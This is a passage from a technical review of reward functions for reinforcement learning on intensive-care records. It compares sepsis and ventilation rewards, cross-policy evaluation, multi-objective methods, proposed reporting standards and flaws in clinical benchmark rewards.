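Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards, and m is the margin by which the first should exceed the second. Both m and the pair's weight, w, grow with the gap in scores. The weight also depends on relevance. If the scores are 5 and 2 and the relevance ratings are 0.9 and 0.8, w is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. The finished reward is calculated only from measurements and doses, so the policy can work before a discharge summary exists.

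Shuffling the scores among patients almost removed the learned reward's correlation with outcomes, so the summaries contained information about outcomes. With the correct scores, the total learned reward had a correlation of −0.57 with death, slightly weaker than the −0.64 for a survival reward, but its correlation with days free of organ support was stronger (0.48 against 0.38).

### Do the recovery results favour the learned reward?

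By Tan and colleagues' measure, the distance between actual and recommended doses, the learned reward did about as well on mortality as survival alone. It did better on three measures of recovery:

- days alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or renal replacement therapy during the first week
- hours until shock resolved, meaning 12 hours without vasopressors or low blood pressure
- a discharge score, from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home

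The table shows the adjusted change in each measure for every standard deviation increase in distance.

| Reward | Support-free days | Hours to shock resolution | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival alone | −0.62 | +5.1 | −0.33 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.64 | +5.4 | −0.38 |
| NEWS2 and survival | −0.49 | +6.5 | −0.30 |
| Learned from summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | −0.47 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.2 | +0.06 |

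Patients whose treatment was closer to what the learned policy recommended had more support-free days and recovered from shock sooner. These are only associations, because doctors treated all the patients in the usual way, without using the policy.

The first two measures also depend directly on treatment, because a patient on vasopressors accrues no support-free time and still counts as being in shock. If a policy recommends few vasopressors, patients who receive them will be further from its advice and will, by definition, do worse on both measures. The learned policy appears to recommend few vasopressors, so it would look better on these measures even if its advice had no effect on recovery.

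The results for random doses show that the method measures more than the quality of the recommended doses. Patients whose treatment differed more from the random doses had more support-free days and recovered from shock about four hours sooner. Random dosing produces high doses much more often than doctors prescribe them, so the treatment of patients who needed little differed most from the random doses.

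The discharge score does not count drugs, but it overlaps with the training signal because the language model's instructions explain how to interpret death, hospice, new dialysis and discharge home. Mortality is not independent of the training signal either, because all deaths score below all survivals.

Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam and found a smaller advantage. For support-free days, the figures were −0.59 with the learned reward and −0.52 with survival alone. For shock, they were 5.6 and 4.4 hours, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap for both outcomes. A fairer endpoint would be one that neither the summary nor the dose determines, such as survival and independence a year later.

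The scoring scale also contains value judgements. It ranks a slow death above a sudden one and usually places a move to hospice at 3, below partial recovery, even if the patient wanted comfort care. Zhao argues that learning a reward from preferences or language does not remove such choices. In this study, the researchers made them when writing the language model's instructions.

### Earning the reward without helping the patient

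A policy can earn a high reward while doing badly on outcomes the reward leaves out. Zhao gives the example that a reward for shorter hospital stays can favour discharging patients too early. Rewarding adherence has a similar weakness, because patients may adhere to a treatment that does not help them.

Sepsis policies cannot discharge patients, but they can learn to prefer doses that tend to precede discharge. In hospital records, these are often low doses, because patients who are nearly well need little treatment. Nanayakkara's survival objective could encourage this preference, because it counts every discharge as a full success. The study also excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, so its policy could not learn from those deaths.

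medR's time decay creates a similar incentive. Using the sample formula and a discount factor of 0.99, suppose one patient's record ends after 24 hours with a health potential of 0.6 before decay, and another's ends after 72 hours with 0.9. The final potentials contribute 0.33 and 0.15 to the return. If the two patients started in the same condition and received treatment of the same total cost, the reward would favour the shorter, less complete recovery. Counting readmissions and deaths after discharge would reduce this problem.

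Xu and colleagues defend counting deaths only until discharge from intensive care. They argue that a policy should be judged only on what it can control, and that penalising it for a death 60 days later could train it not to stabilise and discharge patients. But if later deaths carry no penalty, training does not discourage discharges that lead to them. A window of perhaps 30 days would be a compromise, though it would still include some deaths that treatment in intensive care could not have prevented.

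Xu and colleagues identify two other loopholes. A reward for keeping blood pressure between 70 and 80 mm Hg encourages the use of drugs that raise blood pressure, whether or not they help the organs. And a policy rewarded for every stable hour can gain by keeping a patient stable without improving their health. medR avoids rewarding stability alone by rewarding changes in health, but its sepsis formula still includes blood pressure, so only the dose penalty discourages using drugs just to raise it.

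Researchers often try to close loopholes with large penalties. Zhao warns that an algorithm can trade a penalty against other rewards, so absolute clinical prohibitions should not rely on penalties alone. Suppose survival earns +100, death earns −100 and an unsafe dose incurs a penalty of 10. If the algorithm wrongly estimates that the dose raises survival from 80 to 86 per cent, the expected gain of 12 outweighs the penalty and the policy recommends the dose. Removing the dose from the available treatments prevents this, however large the error.

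## Can one policy be tested against several rewards?

Researchers who cannot agree on a reward can still check whether a policy does well under several rewards. In cross off-policy evaluation (cross-OPE), they train a policy under one weighting of a composite reward and score it under other weightings. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in a study of ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19.

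### The Dutch ventilation study

The study used 1,118 admissions from a database covering 25 Dutch intensive care units. The average stay was 12.8 days, divided into one-hour steps. At each step the program chose a level of PEEP and a share of oxygen in the air. An appendix to the paper, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, gives the reward as

r = w × (interim reward) + (terminal reward, at the last step only)

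The interim reward scores gas exchange using the PF ratio and dead space. The PF ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes in. A low ratio means that the lungs transfer oxygen poorly. A ratio above 300 earns 3 points an hour. Below 300, most of the points depend on whether the ratio has changed by more than 20 per cent. Dead space is the air in each breath that takes no part in gas exchange.

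The terminal reward depends on when a patient dies or leaves intensive care:

| Time | Death in intensive care | Death in hospital after intensive care | Survivor leaves intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 days | −300 | −300 | +150 |
| 3 to 7 days | −200 | −150 | +100 |
| 7 to 14 days | −100 | −50 | +50 |
| 14 to 28 days | −100 | −10 | +50 |
| After 28 days | −200 | — | — |

Survivors earn a further 150 for going home, 50 for moving from home to a care facility, and 10 for returning to one. A patient who leaves intensive care on day 5 and later goes home therefore earns 250. Roggeveen and colleagues included length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because they had too little information about patients after discharge. Some of the table's values are odd, since a death in intensive care on day 10 carries half the penalty of one on day 5 or day 30.

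### From 138,240 policies to 9,635

Roggeveen and colleagues did not know how much gas exchange should count relative to the final outcome, so they tried six values of w: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They trained 69,120 neural networks, varying the weighting, the design of the network and the training settings.
2. They derived two policies from each network. One always picks the setting with the highest Q-value. The other can move PEEP and oxygen by only one level at a time while the patient is on the ventilator. This gave 138,240 policies.
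3. They scored the policies with MAGIC, an estimator that blends importance sampling with a model's predictions. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 (12 per cent) performed well.
4. They scored these 17,182 under the weightings on which they had not been trained, and 9,635 (56 per cent) passed again.
5. They took the 100 best for clinical inspection.

A policy appears to have passed if its estimated value was higher than that of the clinicians' treatment. If so, 44 per cent of the policies that seemed to beat clinicians under one weighting failed to do so under another, even though the patients and reward components were the same. Researchers using a single weighting would have had no reason to reject these policies.

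The inspection showed that one model gave unusually low Q-values to one ventilator setting, PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100 per cent oxygen, even though the model ranked in the top tenth and had only positive results under every weighting. A policy based on it would rarely recommend that setting. Roggeveen and colleagues considered this bias serious enough that it could rule the model out for clinical use.

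They don't explain the bias, but two causes are plausible. Doctors give this much oxygen mainly to very ill patients, so the model may have attributed the effects of the illness to the setting. The reward may also have contributed, because the share of oxygen in the inhaled air is the denominator of the PF ratio. If a doctor raises that share and the patient's blood oxygen rises less than proportionally, the ratio falls. Both causes would affect all six weightings.

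### How the weight decides the winner

Suppose policy X earns 4 on the interim part and 1 on the terminal part, while policy Y earns 1 and 3. With weight w on the interim part, X scores 4w + 1 and Y scores w + 3. X wins when 4w + 1 > w + 3, which means when w is above two thirds. Suppose also that the clinicians earn 2 and 1.3. The six weightings then give these scores:

| w | Policy X | Policy Y | Clinicians |
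|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.25 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 33 | 11 | 17.3 |

X beats the clinicians in every row, so it passes cross-OPE, although it does worse than they do on the terminal part. If that part measures survival, X has passed all six tests even though fewer patients would survive under it than under the clinicians. Y does much better than the clinicians on the terminal part but fails at weights of 2 and above. The result depends on the range of weights, and a researcher who had also tried 0.1 would have rejected X.

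The table's six rows also contain less information than they appear to. A policy's lead over the clinicians is w times its lead on the interim part plus its lead on the terminal part, so it changes linearly with w. If the lead is positive at 0.25 and at 8, it must be positive at every weight between them, and the four middle tests add nothing. MAGIC's estimates may not follow this line exactly, because the way it blends its two sources can change with the reward. Still, the policies that failed in the Dutch study probably did better than clinicians on one part of the reward and worse on the other. Publishing the two parts separately would show whether they did and let readers apply any weight they liked.

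The range from 0.25 to 8 also favours gas exchange more than it seems, because the interim reward accumulates every hour. Without discounting, a patient who is off the ventilator and keeps a PF ratio above 300 for an average stay collects about 920 interim points. These add 230 to the total reward at the lowest weight, which is nearly as much as the largest penalty for death, and over 7,000 at the highest.

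### What reweighting cannot reveal

Roggeveen and colleagues state that each part of the reward must reflect a desirable outcome on its own. Their interim reward does not fully meet this condition. A patient who is breathing well off the ventilator earns 72 interim points for an extra day in intensive care. If that day delays discharge from day 3 to day 4, the terminal reward falls by 50. When the interim reward has a weight of 1 or more, the longer stay earns more in total, even though the terminal reward favors earlier discharge.

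All six rewards have the same components, so they all omit the same outcomes, such as delirium. A policy that made patients delirious would score no lower under any weighting unless the delirium also affected gas exchange, survival or discharge.

Reweighting would also leave an error in a component uncorrected. The formula printed in the appendix subtracts a point when a PF ratio below 300 rises by more than 20 per cent and adds one when it falls by that much. The signs are presumably a misprint, since a higher ratio is better. But if the team had trained and tested its policies with these signs, cross-OPE would have repeated the mistake six times.

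In Rhee's stroke study, a flaw persisted after a larger change to the reward. When Rhee replaced patients' disability at three months with their disability at one year, the learned policy still appeared to beat doctors, by 0.0133 (p = 0.001). After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the advantage disappeared (−0.0004, p = 0.84). Changing the date had not removed the effect of severity. In the Dutch study, severity probably affects both gas exchange and survival, so changing the balance between them would not remove that effect either.

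The estimator's errors also carry over from one reward to the next. Roggeveen and colleagues kept 30 per cent of their admissions, about 335, for testing and scored every policy on them. Importance weights don't depend on the reward, so if a few survivors have most of the weight and also had good gas exchange, the policy will look good under all six rewards. In the sepsis experiment by Luo and colleagues, random doses beat clinicians under all three rewards, so they would have passed a test that compares policies across several rewards. Choosing the best of 138,240 policies on the same few hundred patients makes lucky results even more likely. Roggeveen and colleagues accept that cross-OPE reduces the problems of off-policy evaluation but doesn't solve them.

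Testing a policy against more rewards cannot supply missing evidence about rare treatments. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from MIMIC-III records. The simulator estimates a treatment's outcome only if clinicians gave it more than 20 times in the same patient state. Otherwise, the outcome is assumed. A policy that picks treatments at random has an estimated survival rate of 78 per cent if rare treatments are assumed to work like the average of the common ones, and about 1 per cent if they are assumed always to kill.

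Alif and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest and highest survival consistent with the records for each policy. They counted one policy as better only if its lowest value exceeded the other's highest. Among pairs in which at least one policy used rare treatments, this rule settled 6.6 per cent of comparisons. The share rose to 46.3 per cent when they assumed that rare treatments were no better than common ones, which is impossible to confirm from the records. Survival was the only reward, so these comparisons were uncertain even though the goal was the same.

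### Restricting the reward to what the records can test

Cross-OPE starts with a set of rewards and looks for policies that do well under all of them. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask which rewards a researcher can responsibly use with a given set of records. They write the reward as a weighted sum of components, so a policy's value is each weight times the policy's expected total for that component, added together. They call a set of weights admissible if the policy trained on it meets two conditions:

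- **Consistency:** the policy's value is close to that of the clinicians' treatment. The ratio of the two values must lie between 1/Δc and Δc.
- **Evaluability:** the estimate of the policy's value is reasonably precise. Its lower confidence bound must be at least (1 − Δe) times the estimate.

For ventilator weaning, they set Δc at 1.8 and Δe at 0.4. If the clinicians' treatment is worth 10, the new policy must be worth between 5.6 and 18. If its estimated value is 15, the lower bound must be at least 9. The consistency condition also rejects policies that seem far better than clinicians, on the reasoning that a large departure from practice more often means the researcher forgot a constraint.

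When a researcher's preferred weights fail, an algorithm searches for the closest weights that pass. Prasad and colleagues tested it on 6,883 admissions of patients who left hospital successfully after ventilation. The reward penalized more than 48 hours on the ventilator, reinsertion of the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. The table shows the weights the search reached from four starting points, and the effective sample size before and after.

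| Starting point | Final weight on long ventilation | Final weight on putting the tube back in | Final weight on abnormal vital signs | Effective sample size before | Effective sample size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on long ventilation | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 8 | 14 |
| All weight on putting the tube back in | −0.07 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 304 | 352 |
| All weight on abnormal vital signs | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.66 | 32 | 37 |
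| Equal weights | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16 | 33 |

The adjustment helped in every case, and in the first it added sensible penalties that the researcher had left out. But the evaluations of three of the four final policies still rest on the equivalent of fewer than 40 patients, from a test set of 3,883 admissions.

The third row is more worrying because its weight of −0.21 turns the penalty for reinserting the tube into a reward. Both conditions concern the records, and neither tests whether a doctor would accept the weights, so a clinician would still have to check the signs of the weights.

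Staying close to past practice also preserves its biases. The weights that passed clustered around values that favour keeping patients on the ventilator longer, which Prasad and colleagues recognise as a known tendency of clinicians. In a simulation of HIV treatment, where the true weights had sizes of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the method started from equal weights and moved to 0.11, 0.57 and 0.32. That is a good recovery, but the simulated doctor had learned from the true reward, whereas real doctors may have a different goal or pursue the right one badly.

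### Reporting each goal separately

Multi-objective methods postpone the choice of weights by keeping a separate score for each goal. They discard a policy only if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that remain are called Pareto-optimal. In the example above, X, Y and the clinicians' treatment are all Pareto-optimal, because X scores highest on the interim part, Y scores highest on the terminal part, and the clinicians' treatment falls between them on both.

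Pareto-optimality can preserve options that no weighting of the goals would choose. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give the example of three treatments that score 1 and 9, 9 and 1, and 4.9 and 4.9 on two goals. If the two weights add up to 1, the moderate treatment always scores 4.9, while the better of the two extreme ones always scores at least 5. No weighting would therefore choose the moderate treatment, although many patients might prefer it. Pareto-optimality keeps all three treatments because none of them beats another on both goals.

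Lizotte and Laber applied the idea to a trial of 1,460 people with schizophrenia, with symptom relief and body weight as the goals. The trial randomly assigned most patients to one of five drugs, and patients could later switch. Because of the random assignment, differences in severity are much less likely to distort a comparison of first treatments in this trial than in the hospital records.

An earlier method that used weighted sums recommended an average of 2.26 drugs per patient state, compared with 4.14 for the Pareto method. For many patients, the earlier method left only olanzapine, which did better on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did better on weight. The Pareto method recommended more drugs partly because it kept moderate options and partly because it allowed patients to change their priorities after trying a drug.

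Lizotte and Laber regard the wider choice as an advantage, and it is one for a patient who knows which side effects matter most. But the method gives little guidance, since it kept an average of 4.14 of the five drugs and ruled out none in 32 per cent of states. A stricter version kept a drug only if no other drug beat it whatever treatment followed, and ignored differences of less than 2.5 percentile points on either goal. This reduced the average to 2.56. None of the versions accounted for statistical uncertainty in the scores.

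*An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) uses separate scores to decide when to order blood tests. Its reward has four components: whether the patient's SOFA score has just risen by at least 2, whether treatment follows the test, how much new information the test provides, and the test's cost. On 2,424 admissions in the test set, the learned policy had a better estimated score than clinicians on all four components for each of four blood tests. This result does not depend on how the components are weighted, so it avoids the problem with policy X.

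Such a test still depends on the estimator, which in this study often gave random policies higher scores than clinicians. The study also needed something like a weight. Its rule was to order a lab test only if doing so was better on every component of the reward, but ordering a test normally adds to the cost, so Cheng and colleagues allowed some slack on cost. They adjusted the slack until the policy ordered about as many tests as clinicians had in the training data.

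Their headline result was 44 per cent fewer white blood cell counts. They treated a run of recommendations as one order if no clinician had ordered the test in between, reasoning that the first test would have made the others unnecessary. This is reasonable, but they had matched the total number of orders to clinicians' practice, so much of the reduction may come from the counting rule.

More recent methods train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so a doctor could change them without retraining. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three such policies with three fixed ones on MIMIC-IV, with survival and a short stay as the goals. The table gives the estimated values with all the weight on a short stay, equal weights, and all the weight on survival. WIS is weighted importance sampling and FQE is fitted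 Q evaluation.

| Policy | WIS, short stay | WIS, equal | WIS, survival | FQE, short stay | FQE, equal | FQE, survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer (adjustable) | 0.909 | 0.881 | **0.913** | 0.588 | **0.575** | 0.529 |
| Conditioned Pareto Q-learning (adjustable) | 0.911 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive Pareto Q-learning (adjustable) | **0.912** | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
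| Conservative Q-learning (fixed) | 0.883 | **0.883** | 0.883 | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| Double deep Q-network (fixed) | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.567 | 0.571 | **0.574** |
| Imitation of clinicians (fixed) | 0.904 | 0.475 | 0.045 | **0.601** | 0.565 | 0.529 |

Five of the six policies rank first in at least one column. The two estimators agree on the best policy for only two of the study's 11 weightings. Many of the importance sampling estimates are very imprecise. For example, the decision transformer's estimate of 0.913 for survival has a confidence interval 0.621 wide.

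Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer, a neural network that treats a patient's course as a sequence, adapts well to different priorities. Their scores cannot show this, because changing the reward weights changes the measure as well as the policy. The imitation policy stays the same, yet its importance sampling score falls from 0.904 to 0.045 as the weight moves to survival, and its score with equal weights is the average of the two. To tell whether an adjustable policy adapts, a reader would need separate survival and length-of-stay scores at each setting.

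Learning a good policy for every set of priorities also takes more data than learning a policy for one set. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty to thin coverage of the possible trade-offs, noisy records and a shortage of examples near the Pareto-optimal set. Hospital records are likely to have all three problems, since they contain only the trade-offs that doctors made.

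## What would a shared reward standard have to contain?

A shared reward standard could mean a common way of describing rewards, a common endpoint for judging policies, or a common formula for training them, and each would solve a different problem.

Suppose three teams train sepsis policies on the same database, one with a survival reward, one with the SOFA-and-lactate reward and one with the negative SOFA reward. If all three describe their rewards fully, a fourth team can rebuild the rewards and rescore the policies, but the published scores are still on different scales. If they also report the share of patients alive at 90 days, readers can compare the policies directly even though the training rewards differ, as long as the patients and the estimator are the same. If all three instead train with one formula, readers can see which algorithm learns best under it, but not whether the formula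 was a good choice, because no policy was trained with a different one.

### Describing the reward

In September 2026 Zhao proposed a reporting format called an evidence card, a structured record of what a study established, under which assumptions, and what remains unknown. It covers the data, the evaluation and the clinical setting as well as the reward. For the reward, researchers would give:

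- every component, with its scale and timing
- every constraint, including whether the policy can break it at a cost or not at all
- the people who took part in choosing the components and constraints
- at least one analysis that varies important weights or the time horizon
- the evidence that links any surrogate outcome to patient benefit

Where people disagree about a trade-off, Zhao prefers a set of Pareto-optimal policies to a single weighted return. Zhao also wants studies to present the analysis of different rewards as a main result. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Another part of the card records the policies researchers rejected during development, which would help readers see whether a team had tried one reward or 14.

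The card is one researcher's proposal, and a team could comply with it without telling readers much. In the SOFA-and-lactate formula, for example, doubling the penalty for an unchanged SOFA score lowers the return of an 18-step record by at most 0.45, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 30. A team could vary that penalty, find that nothing changed and call its policy robust. The analysis should vary the discount factor and the weights that matter most, which in this formula are those on lactate and survival.

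Researchers should also publish each component's contribution to the score. Suppose clinicians save 84 of every 100 patients and a learned policy saves 82 but lowers lactate more. Under the same formula, the clinicians might score 10.2 for survival, 1.4 for lactate and 0.4 for SOFA, for a total of 12.0. The policy might score 9.6, 2.4 and 0.3, for a total of 12.3. Readers who saw only the totals would think the policy was better.

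Earlier guidance was mainly about who should choose the reward. In 2018 Gottesman and colleagues recommended that clinicians help to set it, for example by judging whether keeping vital signs within a range will lead to better long-term outcomes. They did not list what to publish about a reward, and their own article would have benefited from such a list. In their main description of the reward, they state only that it is positive for survival and negative for death. They give the exact values, +100 and −100, and the discount factor of 0.95 in a footnote about something else.

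In the 2025 position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data, and that the field should benchmark, publish and credit it as research in its own right. This would give researchers an incentive to do the work that Zhao's card requires. It could also increase the number of rewards in use, since an author gets more credit for a new formula than for reusing an old one. Benchmarking rewards against each other would therefore require a common endpoint.

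None of the three best-known reporting checklists for clinical AI has an item on the reward function. TRIPOD+AI is for prediction models, CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of AI systems, and DECIDE-AI is for their early use in clinics. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI must define the trial's main outcome, so readers would know how the researchers judged a policy but not necessarily what they had trained it to do.

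### A reward statement for one sepsis study

The table below is a reward statement for the SOFA-and-lactate reward that Raghu and colleagues published in November 2017. It covers what Zhao's card requires and details that have caused problems in other studies.

| Item | Entry | In the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | reward each improvement in health and penalise each decline | stated |
| SOFA unchanged and above zero | −0.025 per step | stated |
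| Change in SOFA | −0.125 per point of increase | stated |
| Change in lactate | −2 × tanh(change) | stated |
| Final reward | +15 for survival, −15 for death | stated |
| Which deaths count | in intensive care or in hospital | unclear |
| Last step | final reward added to the intermediate reward, or in place of it | unclear |
| Time step | 4 hours | stated |
| Discount factor | — | not given with the reward |
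| How the team chose the constants | by trying several settings | stated |
| Settings tried and rejected | — | missing |
| Reason for weighting lactate so heavily | — | missing |
| Results with other weights | — | missing |

The discount factor is the most important gap. For a patient with a 13-step record, the difference of 30 between survival and death is worth 26.6 at the first step if the factor is 0.99, 16.2 if it is 0.95 and 2.1 if it is 0.8. Sepsis researchers have used all three values. At 0.8, a large fall in lactate at the first step, which can earn a reward of up to 2, would almost offset the difference between survival and death.

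The choice between counting deaths in intensive care and counting deaths in hospital has a smaller effect, because relatively few patients survive intensive care and then die in hospital.

The statement should also include units, because they change the output of tanh. A lactate fall of 1 mmol/L earns a reward of 1.52. The same fall is about 9 mg/dL, and a program using mg/dL would give it 2.00, the maximum.

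A complete statement would also cover patients whose records stop before their stay ends. In the AI Clinician's model, assigning these patients' final reward at the cut-off made simulated patients leave intensive care too soon.

### Judging every policy by the same outcome

Xu and colleagues, who developed medR, build on work by Singh and colleagues that separates the reward, which drives learning, from fitness, the external measure of success. They argue that for a learner with limited abilities, working from fixed records, the best reward is not the fitness measure itself. For example, a policy trained on frequent physiological rewards might save more lives than one trained on survival. If so, a common endpoint for judging policies is a better goal than a common training reward, because researchers can still find out which rewards work.

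The endpoint has to be independent of the training rewards. Yu and Huang estimate mortality for policies trained under seven rewards, but they do so by converting returns into death rates. The two measures rank the policies almost identically, so the mortality figures add very little. A useful endpoint would come from the recorded deaths, weighted in the same way for every policy.

Clinical trials have had a similar problem. Researchers studying the same disease measured different outcomes, so reviewers could not combine their results. Many fields have responded with a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that researchers should measure in every trial of a condition. They can also measure any others they choose.

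Agreeing on such a list takes a lot of work. The organisers usually collect outcomes from earlier trials and interviews with patients. Patients, clinicians and researchers then rate each outcome in several rounds of a survey, seeing the group's ratings between rounds. Participants settle the final list at a meeting, but the group must still agree how and when to measure each outcome.

Rheumatologists agreed on a core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis in the early 1990s, and most of the recent drug trials measure all of them. The set left out fatigue, which researchers added in the 2000s after patients said how much it mattered to them. A reward written only by engineers and doctors could also omit outcomes that matter to patients.

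In 2019, an international group published a core outcome set for trials of mechanical ventilation. It has six outcomes: death, time on the ventilator, successful removal of the breathing tube, reinsertion of the tube, length of stay and quality of life. None of the five ventilation rewards compared earlier covers all six, and databases such as MIMIC don't record quality of life after discharge.

The group agreed on which outcomes to measure but did not decide how many days on a ventilator are as bad as a death. A core outcome set therefore can't serve as a training reward without further choices. A reinforcement-learning equivalent would be a short table for each policy, with a separate estimate for each outcome. A sepsis table might list deaths within 90 days, new dialysis at discharge and the share of patients who go home. Researchers could estimate most of these from existing records,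 although the estimates would be no more reliable than the off-policy methods used to produce them.

### The benchmarks' rewards

Researchers who use the same benchmark, a fixed task for comparing algorithms, already share a training reward. But the reward differs between benchmarks, even among those for sepsis.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, wanted to standardise the sepsis task because researchers had processed the data differently and produced slightly different versions of it. Their simulator gives +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise. They mostly followed the AI Clinician but raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 1, to put survival ahead of speed of treatment, so the expected return is the probability of survival. Random treatment scores 0.78 and the best possible policy scores 0.88, so an algorithm that scores 0.83 has achieved half of the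 possible improvement over random treatment.

*DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) brings together the four simulators that Luo's thesis also uses, each with its own reward. In the sepsis simulator, the reward is +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick's *EpiCare* simulates invented diseases in which a patient can have up to eight courses of treatment. Remission, when the disease goes away, earns 64 points, and a serious adverse event loses 64. Every other step deducts up to 4 points for the treatment and up to 4 for symptoms. Without an adverse event, a patient can therefore lose at most 64 points over all eight courses, as much as remission earns. The published scores are rescaled so that the maximum is 100.

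Sharing a dataset does not standardise the reward. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that defines its sepsis reward per unit of physical time, also has an environment for dangerously low blood pressure. That environment is based on a dataset from the Health Gym project of 3,910 synthetic intensive care stays, with hourly measurements and treatments. Wang and colleagues wrote their own reward for it, and another team using the same records could write a different one.

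| Benchmark | Condition | Reward during treatment | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU-Sepsis | sepsis | none | +1 for survival to 90 days |
| DTR-Bench | sepsis | none | +1 for discharge, −1 for death |
| DTR-Bench | cancer, chemotherapy | healthy cells − tumour cells + immune cells − dose | none |
| DTR-Bench | cancer, chemotherapy and radiotherapy | reduction in tumour cells since the start | +100 if the tumours are gone, −100 if one grows too large |
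| DTR-Bench | type 1 diabetes | low-risk blood sugar, with a penalty for sudden changes | +100 if blood sugar stays between 10 and 600 mg/dL, −100 if not |
| EpiCare | invented diseases | minus the cost of treatment and symptoms | +64 for remission, −64 for an adverse event |
| MedGym | sepsis | −(modified SOFA) − vasopressor penalty | none |
| MedGym | low blood pressure | pressure in range, with penalties for vasopressors and high lactate | none |

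### Does a small difference between benchmarks matter?

The sepsis rewards in ICU-Sepsis and DTR-Bench look almost the same, but they differ greatly in how they score patients who are still ill when the simulation ends. DTR-Bench gives a reward of 0 for such a patient, which is higher than the reward for a death, so a policy can score well by keeping patients alive without curing them.

The published results suggest that this happened. Luo and colleagues give an average return and a standard deviation for each algorithm. If every patient earns −1, 0 or +1 once, these two numbers determine the share of patients with each outcome. The table shows the shares calculated this way for the hardest version of the sepsis simulator. Double DQN is a version of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values, and C51 is a version that predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average.

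| Policy | Average return | Standard deviation | Discharged | Died | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three naive rules | −0.82 | 0.58 | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Double DQN | −0.12 | 0.57 | 11% | 23% | 66% |
| DQN | −0.08 | 0.46 | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| C51 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 1% | 6% | 92% |

C51 has the highest score of all the algorithms tested, although only about 1 per cent of its patients recovered enough to be discharged. If the reward were +1 for discharge and 0 for everything else, double DQN would rank first of these four policies and C51 last, behind a rule that needs no learning. Neither ranking is clearly right, because C51 had the fewest deaths but the simulation does not show what happened to its remaining patients.

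These percentages are inferred from rounded figures. The paper also describes discharged patients as continuing to collect rewards, and if they did, the calculation would be wrong. But the standard deviation for the naive rule is almost exactly what a single reward of +1 or −1 would produce.

The third sepsis benchmark rewards organ function, but its version of SOFA differs from the clinical score. Wang and colleagues leave out clotting because too many measurements were missing, and they grade the lungs by oxygen saturation. They also add a vasopressor penalty to a score that already counts the dose, and they give the size of that penalty only as a symbol, λ. Two studies could both use a reward called "negative SOFA" and still give the same patient different rewards.

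### Fixed rewards can still be flawed

The benchmarks' formulas have received less scrutiny than a standard would need. The diabetes reward in DTR-Bench takes the logarithm of the standard blood sugar risk function, which grows quickly at dangerous levels. The logarithm largely reverses the intended effect. As printed, the formula gives 4.1 for a reading of 112 mg/dL and 1.8 for 120, both safe levels. It gives 0.1 for 70 and −0.6 for 40, a level that can cause seizures. The harmless change from 112 to 120 therefore lowers the reward by more than three times as much as the drop from 70 to 40.

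MedGym's blood pressure reward gives 1 point when mean pressure is between 65 and 80 mm Hg. The reward falls slowly outside that range, to 0.84 at 60. Half the maximum vasopressor dose subtracts 0.2. If lactate is normal in both cases, leaving a patient at 60 without the drug therefore scores 0.84, slightly more than the 0.80 for using half the maximum dose to reach 65. Yet Wang and colleagues define acute hypotension as a pressure below 65. Their separate safety limits cover high pressure, lactate, urine output and blood oxygen, but not low pressure. Persistently low pressure might eventually lead to a breach of one of these limits, but the formula does not guarantee it.

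In EpiCare, rare harms barely affect the average return. DQN scores 75.2 and implicit Q-learning (IQL) scores 72.5, but DQN causes 25 adverse events per 10,000 trials and IQL causes 22. Even if each of the three extra events turned a perfect score into the worst possible score for a trial with an adverse event, DQN's average would fall by less than 0.1 points. The difference in adverse events may be due to chance, but readers can see it only because Hargrave and colleagues reported adverse events as well as returns.

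They also report the average time to remission, and warn that this average includes only patients who reached remission. An algorithm that quickly brings a few easy cases to remission could look faster than one that brings nearly everyone to remission. A common endpoint therefore needs a rule for patients who never reach it.

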